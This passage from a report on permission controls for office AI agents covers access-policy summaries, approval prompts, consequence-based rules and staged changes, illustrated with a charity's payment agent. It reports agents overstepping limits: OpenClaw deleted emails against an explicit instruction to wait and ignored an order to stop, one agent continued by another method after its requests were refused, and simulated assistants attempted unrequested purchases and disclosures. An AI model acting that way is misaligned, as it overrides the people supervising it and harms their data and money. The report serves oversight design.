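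The division of labour is similar to PolicySummarizer's. As an alternative, Kumar and colleagues gave a language model the raw log and asked it for the rules directly. Its results worsened sharply beyond about 500 entries, whereas the conventional algorithm improved with more data.

Kumar and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge the reports instead of managers. It was given the formal rules and the prose and scored how accurately the prose captured each rule. Average scores for five sets of rules ranged from 90.0% to 99.8%. The lowest was for a set of only three rules, where the report had merged two overlapping rules into one. Two of the three rules scored 100%, so the third scored about 70%. A manager who received that report would have been misinformed about one rule in three, which is hard to tell from the 90% average. The scores also measure only whether the prose matches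 the rules, and a dean who reads an accurate report may still be unable to say who can open a given file.

Another concern is that the instructions for writing the report require a professional, authoritative tone and a closing section that emphasises how the policy protects the organisation's assets. A policy that left Payroll open would get the same kind of ending, so a reader might be reassured regardless of what the rules allowed.

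A log is also an incomplete guide to effective access because it shows what people and programs have done, but little of what else they could do. If the charity's agent has never opened Payroll, a summary based on its log may not mention Payroll, even though the agent can open the folder. Such a summary can also leave out one-off exceptions. On simulated logs from an organisation that set permissions file by file, LANTERN's rules accounted for 80% to 89% of the recorded access. Kumar and colleagues regard the rest as individual permissions with no pattern, which the algorithm is right to ignore. That is reasonable when the aim is to find the general policy, but an auditor would probably want to see those exceptions first.

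Most of the tests used clean, artificial logs, and Kumar and colleagues expect that results may differ on real, incomplete logs. LANTERN may be most useful for showing department heads how their staff and agents have used their access, as a starting point for questions about what the rules should be.

### What a trustworthy plain-language rule needs

None of these systems gives the charity's manager a sentence that they can both read and rely on, but together they suggest how to produce one. The sentence has to match the policy in force. A program can generate it from the policy using fixed patterns, as PERMIS does, or a language model can draft it and other software can reject any draft that doesn't allow exactly the same requests as the policy. The second approach requires a draft precise enough to compare with the policy, and "the agent has appropriate access to finance files" is too vague.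 The sentence should also name any groups it depends on and show whether the agent belongs to them.

Worked cases let the manager check the rules without reading them. Each case is a concrete request with the decision that someone expects, and the system supplies the decision it would actually make. For the charity's original two rules, the manager's cases might look like this:

| May the invoice agent ... | Manager's answer | System's decision |
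|---|---|---|
| open Northgate's invoice? | Yes | Allowed |
| read the supplier register? | Yes | Allowed |
| open the March salaries? | No | Allowed |
| read the trustees' minutes, outside the Finance folder? | No | Refused |

The manager can see the problem with Payroll in the third row without knowing anything about groups or combination methods. The list should include requests the system ought to allow as well as ones it ought to refuse, because a policy that refused everything would pass a list made up only of refusals.

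Mostofa and colleagues used cases of this kind to test policies for 228 software projects. One language model wrote a policy from each project's code and documentation, and a different model used the same material to write requests and the expected decision for each. The policies agreed with the expected decisions in 76.3% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the policy language and the model. People who reviewed a sample of 390 cases judged 91.5% to 96.9% of them correct. A model could therefore draft most of the charity's cases, but the manager, who knows what the agent is for, should confirm the expected decisions because a few will be wrong. Mostofa and colleagues also warn that two models working from the same documents can make the same mistake, in which case the test would not catch it.

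Cases cover only the requests that somebody thought to include. If nobody includes a request for the folder of disciplinary records, the table will not show that the folder is open to the agent. The manager also needs the checked sentence because it covers everything the agent can reach. The same cases would work for rules that sort actions by their consequences or make the agent ask for approval, with "ask first" as a third possible decision.

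The manager also needs a statement of what has changed, based on a comparison of effective access before and after. Comparing only the text can make a change look larger or smaller than it is. When Vatsa and colleagues compared 546 altered policies with their originals, 126 allowed exactly the same requests despite the different wording, and 302 allowed more. The alterations were artificial, so the proportions may differ for real edits. PolicySummarizer lists both what only the new policy allows and what only the old one allowed. After the contractor fixes the charity's rules, the statement might read: "The invoice agent can no longer read the Payroll folder. It has gained no new access."

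Effective access can also change when nobody has edited a rule. If the contractor adds the agent to a group so that it can use a shared calendar, the agent can also read everything else that group can read, even though the list of rules stays the same. The software should repeat the comparison whenever a group's membership changes, so that the manager does not have to wait for the next periodic access review to find out.

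## Setting and approving an agent's permissions in everyday terms

Rules about folders and groups cover only part of what an agent does. It may also send emails, prepare payments and delete records, so somebody has to decide which tools it may use. A finance manager can't easily tell what a tool does from a name like `pmt_exec_v2`, and there may be dozens of tools to review. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers, about 15 per server, so an agent connected to four servers could easily have 60.

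### Permissions by consequence

Yan instead proposes sorting tools into four groups by what they can do to the people who use them: spend money, send or publish information, delete something, or access private information. The manager makes one decision per group, which covers every tool in it, whoever supplied the tool.

A standing rule is a decision made in advance to "allow", "ask" about or "never" allow a kind of action. An "ask" rule triggers an approval prompt, which is a request for a person to allow or deny one action before it runs.

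More detailed labels underlie the four groups. They record the type of action, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the action affects other people, money or the physical world. Yan keeps the type of action separate from the sensitivity of the data because an action like reading a bank record changes nothing but involves sensitive data. A system that used only the type of action would treat it the same as reading a weather forecast.

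Four groups are easy to understand but coarse. Suppose the charity's manager chooses "never" for private information, to keep the agent out of Payroll. The supplier register contains bank details, so the same rule could also stop the agent from reading the register, which it needs to do its job. If the manager chooses "allow", the rule doesn't protect Payroll. The manager may well settle on "ask", as most people in Yan's study did.

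### How a proxy labels tools and applies the rules

To put such rules into effect, Yan built a proxy, which intercepts tool calls before they run. It works as follows:

1. When the agent connects to a server, the proxy receives the server's list of tools.
2. A language model reads each tool's name, description and required inputs, and labels its consequences. The proxy saves the labels.
3. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy looks up the labels and the rules that apply to them. If several rules apply, it follows the strictest.
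4. The proxy forwards the call, shows an approval prompt or blocks the call. It also shows a prompt if no rule applies or if the model had low confidence in its labels.

To test the labels, three people independently labelled 120 tools. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and compared the model's answers with the three people's consensus on the other 100. The model's full set of action labels exactly matched the consensus for 69.0% of those tools, and its main action matched for 90.0%. The set was deliberately chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so accuracy on an ordinary collection might be higher.

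The gap between the two figures comes from secondary labels. For example, a calendar tool might mainly create events but also email an invitation to every guest. If the model labels only the first effect, a "never" rule for sending will not stop the invitations.

Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked, and it wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Showing a prompt whenever the model had low confidence reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This helped only a little because the model was usually confident even when it was wrong. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. Yan did not test it against suppliers who write deliberately misleading descriptions.

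An office could avoid many of these errors by having someone check the saved labels. The charity's IT contractor could reasonably check the labels for sixty tools, and after that would only need to check tools that were new or had changed.

The proxy also labels tools rather than individual calls, and checking the labels would not solve that problem. The charity's agent probably uses one tool to read both Northgate's invoice and the March salaries, and another to email both registered suppliers and strangers. The charity therefore needs rules that limit the agent's effective access to folders. For emails, it needs a rule about recipients, such as "Allow emails to addresses in the supplier register and ask about all others." Ordinary software can enforce that rule by checking the recipient's address against the register. With this rule, the manager in the Northgate case would have seen a prompt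 if the agent had taken the address from the invoice.

### A simulated day with 113 supervisors

In August 2026, Yan tested consequence rules on 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant for a day that included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing planning a trip. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The tasks required eleven of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance for $12, reading recent bank transactions, or posting publicly that the user was going away.

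Participants used one of three designs:

- **Approve everything.** The participant received a prompt for all 18 actions.
- **Model review.** A language model compared each action with the task. It let 8 actions run and escalated 10 to the participant.
- **Standing rules.** The participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four groups, and then received prompts only for the actions under "ask". Five harmless actions, such as looking up travel times, belonged to no group and ran automatically.

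Every design gave the same plain description of each action. Yan assigned the actions to groups by hand, so the proxy's labelling errors could not affect the results.

| | Approve everything | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
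| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The estimated gap with model review was 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8). Making several comparisons raises the risk of finding a difference by chance. After Yan corrected for this, only the difference from approving every action remained statistically significant. Participants let nearly all the necessary actions run in every design.

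Standing rules led to fewer prompts than approving everything, but setting them took time. The time saved, about 13 seconds, was too small to distinguish from chance. Yan expects the saving to grow with use because people set the rules only once.

Participants also rated how in control they felt. The ratings were high in all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. The people who let the most overreach through felt about as much in control as everyone else, so a manager's sense of control is a poor guide to whether a permission system works.

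### Where the overreach got through

The 35 people with standing rules set 140 rules in total, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". They faced 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 run, and the "ask" rules sent the remaining 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Those approvals account for most of the 148 overreach actions that took place.

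Model review had the same weakness. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach actions, even though the model escalated all seven to every participant.

There were so many "ask" rules partly because the groups were coarse. Before the simulation, participants had answered two example questions for each group. For spending, sending and deleting, one example was something they had requested and the other was not, while both examples for private information were unrequested. Fifty-three of the "ask" rules came from people who had given different answers to a group's two examples, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have matched both. Another 51 came from people who had answered "ask" both times and seem to have wanted to decide case by case.

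It is less clear why people with standing rules approved more of what they saw. They saw prompts only for groups they had set to "ask", so the strictest people, who had chosen "never", are missing from the 66.8%. This explains at most part of the difference, because even if everyone who did not see a prompt would have refused, the approval rate would be 133 out of 245, or 54%, still higher than in the other two designs. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already been careful, but the study did not test this.

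Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Nobody's money or data was at risk, and participants were told in the instructions that there were no right or wrong answers. All 31 people with standing rules who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, and many may have thought the call was a good idea. But people also approved actions they had earlier rejected. Of the overreach actions that led to a prompt under an "ask" rule, 56 matched an example to which the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of these.

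The participants were imagining their own trip, so they were free to add travel insurance. A finance manager has less freedom with a charity's money, so might be stricter. But the manager would face prompts every working day, whereas the average participant finished the whole study in about 11 minutes.

The study has a single author and needs replication. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more for standing rules only, because that group was smaller. The later recruitment does not seem to explain the result. Among the 94 people recruited before the change, those with standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than those who approved everything, although only 16 of the 94 had standing rules. The designs also differed in several ways, so it is unclear which feature caused the difference.

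An approval also changes what an auditor sees later, because the record would show that a person had agreed to each of those 133 actions. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford uses that phrase for companies that blame an algorithm when something goes wrong. Approval prompts make it possible to blame an employee instead, even one who clicked "allow" on the fortieth prompt of the day.

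### How software practitioners handle prompts

Technical training does not ensure that people review permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Only 47.7% of the 107 said they read requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read requests carefully may be even lower.

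Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 93% of its prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may deserve approval. But one interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely, and another said there were too many to go through, a problem that technical knowledge does not solve.

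About three-quarters of the practitioners said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. That makes sense for program code but would be a bad habit in an office, where an agent can do harm just by reading the wrong file. Consistent with this, 61.7% of those surveyed said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

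Practitioners also considered whether they could undo an action. One relied on backups and on software that keeps old versions of files. Salerno and colleagues recommend stating in the prompt whether an action is reversible, with a stronger warning if it is not. For the charity, a useful prompt might read: "Email the address on Northgate's invoice. This address is not in the supplier register. You cannot recall the email after it goes." The manager would learn what is unusual about the request and what is at stake. Yan's prompts described the action and its recipient or cost, but did not point out that the user had never asked for it. Another experiment could test whether adding this would lead people to refuse more overreach.

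An agent may also find a way around a refusal. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, if the manager refuses an email to the address on Northgate's invoice, the agent might try a contact form on the website listed beside it. A "never" rule for sending would stop both if the proxy had labelled both tools correctly.

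### Predicting what a person would choose

If people tire of permission prompts, software could learn their preferences and answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 205 participants recruited online in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. The participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided which of their data it could share with various tools. They could always share, share once, refuse once or always refuse. In a quarter of the questions, the researchers added data the tool did not need.

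Nearly all participants (97.0%) shared unnecessary data at least once. They shared it 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed that the tool needed it, and still shared it 37.5% of the time when they recognised that it did not. The difference supports the case for explaining requests in terms of the task, although people who spot unnecessary data may also be more cautious in general.

Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts a person's decisions from their earlier ones and from those of people with similar habits. It was correct 85.1% of the time. People chose to share in 69% of the decisions in the data, so a program that always shared would have been correct that often. With no history for a person, the model was correct 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than that program. With one to four earlier queries from the person, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

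Errors were also more common where they could do the most damage. The model was right about hobbies every time, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details. Overall, it would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold. Wu and colleagues suggest automating only high-confidence predictions, which were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of requests. The person would still have to decide the other three-quarters. The test also excluded decisions that participants had made for one occasion only, which may be the hardest to predict.

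Even software that predicted people's approvals perfectly would also learn the ones they give out of habit. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a settled preference. Software that learned from the standing-rules group in Yan's study would have learned to approve two-thirds of the overreach. It is safer for the software to use past decisions to suggest a narrow standing rule, as Yan proposes, and let the person confirm it. For example, after the manager has approved ten emails to the same registered supplier, the software could offer to allow emails to that address and keep asking about new ones.

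### From a setting to an enforced limit

A standing rule is useful only if something enforces it. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and divided the process into three stages.

| Stage | What happens | Ways of doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | The user states what the agent may do | Ordinary sentences, labels such as "private" and "public", a menu of fixed choices, structured rules, or program code. Some systems give the user nothing to set. |
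| Derive | The system turns this into the rule it will use | AI guesses the rule from the user's request, AI translates the user's instructions, a fixed procedure translates them, or the system uses the user's choice exactly as it stands |
| Enforce | Something checks the agent's actions against the rule | AI judges each action, ordinary software checks it, or the user decides each time. Some systems rely on the agent to comply. |

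Six of the 21 proposals let users write permissions in ordinary sentences, which is convenient for non-technical staff. But if AI then translates those sentences into rules, it can make the kinds of mistakes that language models made with Amazon's access policies, and the user may never see the rules.

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in particular: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal basis, and enforcement that always gives the same answer in the same situation. Each quality was present in 11 or 12 proposals, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which a finance office needs to do whenever a job ends or a supplier leaves.

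The weakest arrangement in the table is to rely on the agent to comply, which failed for Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway.

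Yue says this happened because the inbox was too large. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long task fills that space, the software compresses the earlier text to make room. Here, the compressed version left out the instruction to wait. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which probably never filled the space.

Yue then messaged the agent to stop, but it carried on until Yue ran to the computer and shut down the program (Krebs on Security, 2026). The order to stop was just another instruction in the chat. Afterwards the agent apologised and reported that it had saved a "hard rule" to get explicit approval in future. But the rule was text in the agent's own memory, so it still depended on the model following it.

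Software outside the model applies an enforced limit to every call, whatever the model has read or forgotten. OpenClaw has such settings for commands that the agent runs on the user's computer. They can block all commands, allow only those on a list, or allow everything, and a separate setting controls whether the user sees approval prompts. OpenClaw's documentation says that a setup with one trusted user allows everything and shows no prompts by default, and calls this an intentional choice for the user experience. Typing "confirm before acting" into the chat does not change these settings.

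The difference is easy to miss, because "Ask me before you send anything" reads the same in a chat window and on a settings page. Even a settings page is no guarantee. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and found several cases where the controls did less than a user would expect:

- Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, let users mark a tool as "Needs approval". With this setting on, it sometimes created an email draft without asking, and a technical record in the browser showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic about it.
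- In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but an old session still had it if the user reopened it.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a web browser, had no permission settings at all. It freely took actions, such as opening Gmail, that needed permission in the ordinary chat mode.

The other two products had clearer approval rules. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission attached, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. OpenAI's Codex had an explicit switch, off by default, for review by a language model, but it applied to every tool in the session at once. These products change quickly and the companies do not publish their internal workings, so the specific faults may already be gone. In general, users had to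 choose between constant prompts and a model's judgement that they could not easily inspect or control.

The charity's manager could use the same method, since most of it requires no engineering knowledge. Michael and Roesner gave each agent a permission and a task that used it, and repeated the task under every available setting. They then withdrew the permission and tried again. The manager could set sending to "ask", tell the agent to email a colleague, refuse the prompt, and check whether the email arrives. If no prompt appears, or if the email arrives despite the refusal, the setting does not work as labeled. One successful trial proves little, because an agent may behave differently the next time, and Yue's instruction worked for weeks before it failed. The manager should repeat the test with a realistic workload, such as copies of a month's forty invoices, using a test account that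 cannot email real suppliers.

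## Staged data: checking what goes in and what is about to change

An approval prompt usually covers one action and shows little of the data that action is based on. To judge a payment, the charity's manager also needs to know which version of the supplier register the agent read and what else the agent is about to change. Staging lets the manager check both before the changes take effect.

### Choosing what the agent can read

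An organisation can put the files an agent needs in a chosen folder, give the agent a copy of the data with sensitive fields masked, or let it inherit a person's access to the live source.

Microsoft's tutorial *Agent Harness* (2026) shows developers how to build a finance assistant whose file tools work only inside a chosen folder, which holds a spreadsheet of the user's investments. By default, the software asks for approval before the agent reads, saves or deletes a file, though the developer can let the agent read without approval. A chosen folder is easy to review because the manager can open it and see everything in it, which at the charity would be forty invoices and the register. But the limit applies only to the file tools, so an agent that can also search email may find the same salaries there.

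A masked copy hides part of the data. For example, the agent's copy of the register might show only the last four digits of each bank account. The agent could still notice that Northgate's invoice gives a different account, and the payment system could fill in the full number from the real register. If the agent also could not edit the register, it could not send money to a new account. Lightdash, a data analysis product, has a stricter setting that shows the agent the names of fields and the number of rows but no values. Lightdash warns that the agent may still state a figure it has never seen, so masking protects the data but does not make the answers reliable.

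Databricks, a data platform company, argues for inherited access, in which an agent runs under the identity of the person using it and can open only what that person can open. A separate account created for the agent's convenience may be able to read more than any single employee can. Inherited access would have kept the charity's agent out of Payroll if a finance assistant had run it, but not if the manager had, because the manager can read the salaries. Databricks also recommends starting with read-only access to a short list of data and adding to the list only after tests that include requests the system should refuse.

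The data an agent can reach also depends on whose access it inherits. In Lightdash's own app, the agent uses the permissions of whoever is logged in. In Slack, it uses its creator's permissions unless an administrator changes the setting, so a junior employee could get answers from data that only the creator is supposed to see.

### Files that people shared too widely

An AI assistant that inherits a user's permissions also inherits old mistakes in sharing. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, shows users only what they already have permission to view. But in 2024, some companies found that it could let employees read an executive's inbox or sensitive personnel documents, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents*. Some IT departments had given everyone access to systems instead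 of only the people who needed it, which had caused little trouble while ordinary employees had no easy way to find the documents.

One of the report's sources was an unnamed Microsoft employee familiar with customer complaints, but others describe the same problem. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity, who has seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it. Bargury argues that organisations relied on the effort of searching to deter curious staff, and that agents remove this deterrent because they can search without tiring. Zenity has an interest in the problem because it sells products that monitor agents, but Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* also calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot.

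Microsoft's permission reports show causes of oversharing, such as public links and large groups, and count each person once even if they belong to several groups. Site owners can run a site access review with details for each file. Administrators can also ask a Microsoft assistant in plain language to find overshared sites. The owner's review is probably the most useful for a records officer, who knows who should have access and may not have an administrator's account.

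Such a review needs an owner to carry it out. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. Of those surveyed, 47% named teams, groups and sites without an owner as a key concern. Only 43% had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools, and 9% let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it.

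In the same survey, 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could produce a complete access report for an outside auditor within an hour. An hour is a demanding deadline, but 55% would need a day or longer. Syskit, the company behind the survey, sells software for managing these permissions.

### What a reviewer should see

A reviewer of staged input should see where the data came from, who owns it, how old it is, which fields someone removed, and who else can read it. For the charity's copy of the register, this could fit on a small card:

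| Detail | The agent's copy of the supplier register |
|---|---|
| Origin | Supplier register in the finance system |
| Owner | Finance manager |
| Date | Copied on 1 March. The original last changed on 9 March. |
| Removed fields | Phone numbers, and all but the last four digits of bank accounts |
| Who else can read it | All staff and volunteers (64 people) |

The manager can see from the card, without opening the file, that the copy is out of date and that everyone at the charity can read it. The card includes the date the original last changed because the copy's date alone wouldn't show that the copy is out of date. Software should fill in the last row by working out effective access, not by copying the folder's sharing settings.

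Opening the file also helps, but an agent may receive data that a person doesn't see on the screen. A spreadsheet can have hidden columns, hidden sheets and comments, and software that reads the whole file may pass all of them to the agent. Similarly, marking a field as hidden in Lightdash removes it from the menu that people use, but the agent can still query it. Restricting one table also doesn't restrict other tables joined to it. Copying the necessary columns into a new file is safer than hiding the rest.

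Labels can be misleading too. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) points out that a file may be labelled "Highly Confidential" when no rule makes Copilot act on the label. A rule can also fail. In February 2026, as John reports, Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot summarise emails with confidential labels despite policies meant to prevent it. The emails were in users' own sent and draft folders, so the error did not show anyone another person's mail. But a manager who checked the labels and policies would have found nothing wrong.

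A test can find faults that the settings do not show. Bertram asks Copilot the same question before and after a blocking rule takes effect and compares the answers. The charity's manager could put a harmless document that defines an invented phrase in the Payroll folder, then ask the agent what the phrase means. If the agent answers correctly, it can read the folder. If it doesn't, the result is less informative, because the agent may have failed to find the document.

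### Holding changes until someone approves them

To stage a change, software lets the agent read real data but holds back anything the agent tries to write. A person then compares the current values with the proposed ones and approves or rejects the change. If they approve, the software applies exactly the version they saw.

Pimcore, which makes software for managing product data and web content, has shipped a design of this kind. Pimcore's *HITL Proposals* (the letters stand for "human in the loop") describes how it works:

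1. The agent proposes a change to a record.
2. The software checks that the change is valid without making it, then stores it. The model receives only a reference number.
3. A card appears with buttons to view, approve or reject the change. The view shows current values on the left and proposed values on the right.
4. If the user approves, the software retrieves the stored change. It checks that the user still has permission and that nobody has edited the record since the agent made the proposal.
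5. The software applies the stored change.

The model has no part in the last two steps because language models can drop or invent fields when they copy complex data. If the charity's agent had to write out forty payments again after the manager approved them, it could change a digit in an account number, and the manager would appear to have approved a payment to the wrong account.

A proposal can also change while someone is reading it. Suppose the manager opens a batch of payments in one window and asks the agent for a correction in another. Without a version check, clicking "approve" in the first window could release payments the manager has never seen. In Pimcore's system, a review page can specify which version it is showing, and the software refuses the approval if a newer version exists.

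The data behind a proposal may change too. Pimcore compares the date of the record's last edit with the date it stored with the proposal. That catches edits to the record itself, but not necessarily to other records the agent relied on. If a supplier's entry in the register changes, a payment the agent prepared from it on Monday could be wrong by Wednesday, even though nobody has edited the payment. The charity's software would have to check the supplier's entry for changes as well.

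In Pimcore, the agent may write the card's caption, so the manager should judge the change by its values rather than the caption. Pimcore also has tools that write directly, without approval. An agent's configuration determines which tools it gets, so the manager should ask whether it has any of these.

GitLab, which runs a platform for storing code and managing software projects, describes a broader design in its *UX Proposal*. The agent would complete a whole task while the software held back every change, including comments and new project entries. The user would then see all the changes in one view and approve all, some or none of them. Notifications would go out only after approval. GitLab argues that consent means more when people can see what the agent has produced than when they have to decide in advance. It calls the design a long-term concept, not a near-term plan, and has not shipped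 it.

GitLab recognises that approving only some changes is difficult when one change depends on another. If the manager rejects the new bank account for Northgate in the register, the software should also hold the £2,400 payment to that account. A batch can also fail partway through, in which case GitLab wants the software to reverse the completed changes. Some of Pimcore's batches can stop partway, and the card then lists what the software has and has not applied. Such a list is essential for payments. If twenty-five of the forty payments had gone out before a failure and the manager ran the whole batch again, the charity would pay twenty-five suppliers twice.

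Some databases offer a similar arrangement for large sets of records. *GitLake* (2026) describes part of a commercial data platform where agents work on a separate version of the data and people approve what goes into the main one. *Git4Data* (2026) presents a prototype that lists differences row by row. When the prototype combines two versions, it compares both with their common starting point, so it can detect that a person and an agent have edited the same row instead of just keeping the later edit. Both systems are built for data engineers, so a finance manager would need a simpler display.

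### Forty payments and one changed account

Suppose the charity's agent has prepared the month's forty payments, including the £2,400 for Northgate Catering. The manager opens a summary:

| | Invoices | Prepared payments |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 40 | 40 |
| Total | £38,650 | £38,650 |

Everything agrees, and it would still agree if every payment were going to the wrong account. A field-by-field view of the Northgate payment shows what the totals hide:

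| Field | Expected value | Source of expected value | Prepared payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Northgate Catering | Register | Northgate Catering |
| Amount | £2,400 | Invoice | £2,400 |
| Account ending | 3318 | Register before the agent's changes | **9042** |

The view works only if it compares each payment's account number with the one in the register before the agent proposed any changes. A new payment has no earlier version, so an ordinary before-and-after view would show forty new records with nothing to compare them with. If the software compared the payment with the invoice, the account numbers would match, because the agent took the new number from the invoice. They would also match if the software applied the agent's correction to the register first and then compared the payment with the corrected entry.

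Even then, the view shows that the account is different but not whether the change is genuine, so the manager still has to confirm the change with Northgate, using the address in the register.

Checking the total may be risky partly because it feels like a real check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident, in some cases because they had made only generic checks.

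### Whether people inspect proposed changes

People seem to want previews. In interviews for *ECHO* (2026), a study of AI tools for editing slides, ten participants wanted to see and adjust the AI's planned changes, but they did not ask for a full explanation of how the model worked. It is less clear whether previews improve results.

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 spreadsheet users two versions of an Excel agent. One edited the workbook immediately. The other asked questions and presented a short plan, and could not edit anything until the user approved. Fourteen participants said they liked being able to edit the plan, but only two edited it directly, and only ten changed the first plan in any way. Participants preferred the planning version, but the finished workbooks were not notably different.

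The tasks were open-ended, such as making a household budget or choosing a film, and the researchers did not plant errors in the plans, so the study cannot show whether people would have caught a bad plan. Participants answered 88 of the 99 specific questions that the agent asked. At the charity, a question such as "Northgate's account differs from the register. Have you confirmed the change?" might get more thought than a plan with an approve button, though the study did not test this.

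*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* found similarly modest effects from a more detailed view. Sixteen people used one agent that paused after each important change to show the formula and the affected cells, and another that made all its changes and then summarised them. They completed 53% of the subtasks with the pauses and 50% without. An average of 2.12 problems were found per session with the pauses and 1.75 without, but this count includes problems that the tool found itself. Participants felt more in control with the pauses and trusted the agent more. One said that this trust reduced the need to be thorough.

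A confirmation step does not ensure that people check changes closely. *TreeWriter* (2026) tested a tool for writing long documents that highlighted the AI's edits and asked for confirmation before applying them. One participant said the highlighting made it quicker to compare versions, but many said they often accepted suggestions without inspecting them closely.

Large batches probably make this worse, because checking each item takes time and approving them all takes one click. Pimcore's view of a batch has one row per record, and the user has to open each row to see its values, but can approve all the selected rows together. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) reports one finding that suggests the opposite. Software developers stopped an agent early in 39% of responses with more than three actions, compared with 9% of shorter ones. But longer responses also give people more time to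 interrupt, and people can stop an agent without finding its mistake. A manager reviewing forty proposals also can't interrupt the agent, because it has already finished them.

The software could instead separate unusual items from the rest of the batch. The charity's manager would see thirty-nine payments to accounts already in the register and, separately, one payment to an account that is not in it. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this approach. In the study, 12 people updated documents such as project requirements with AI help. Half of them had the software flag conflicts and then resolved these one at a time, although they could have let it revise everything at once. Participants felt more in control with this software than with a chat-based editor and did not report significantly more work.

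Sorting depends on the software being able to identify which differences matter. An invoice for an event the charity had cancelled would still be among the thirty-nine ordinary payments, so the manager should look through those as well.

### What staging cannot hold back

Software can stage an email only before it is sent, by holding it as a draft. But holding every email interrupts tasks that depend on a reply. GitLab's design relies on the agent finishing the whole task before presenting everything for approval, and the charity's agent cannot do that because Northgate cannot answer an email that is still a draft. The manager would have to approve the email first and the payment later.

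Reading is harder to stage because it discloses the data immediately. If the agent opens Payroll while preparing the forty payments, the salaries will have reached the model, and possibly the company that runs it, even if the manager rejects every payment. A fault in an assistant can also expose the data it has access to. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw that could have let an attacker steal data after a single click. Letting an agent read without asking is reasonable in a folder that someone has checked, but riskier when the agent inherits years of old permissions.

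Limiting how much data an agent can read can reduce the harm. Meta gives employees a daily budget for exploring data in its internal systems, based on how much they usually access. The charity's agent needs about forty register entries a month, so a similar limit could stop it from reading the entire register in one afternoon.

### Dry runs and undo

A dry run simulates a plan and shows what would change, but it can miss problems that appear only when the changes take effect. Pimcore's second step includes a limited version of this. Before publishing several new records, it checks for missing mandatory values but not for duplicates in fields that must be unique, so some saves can still fail. Similarly, a dry run of the charity's payments could confirm that every account number has the right format without detecting that one belongs to a fraudster.

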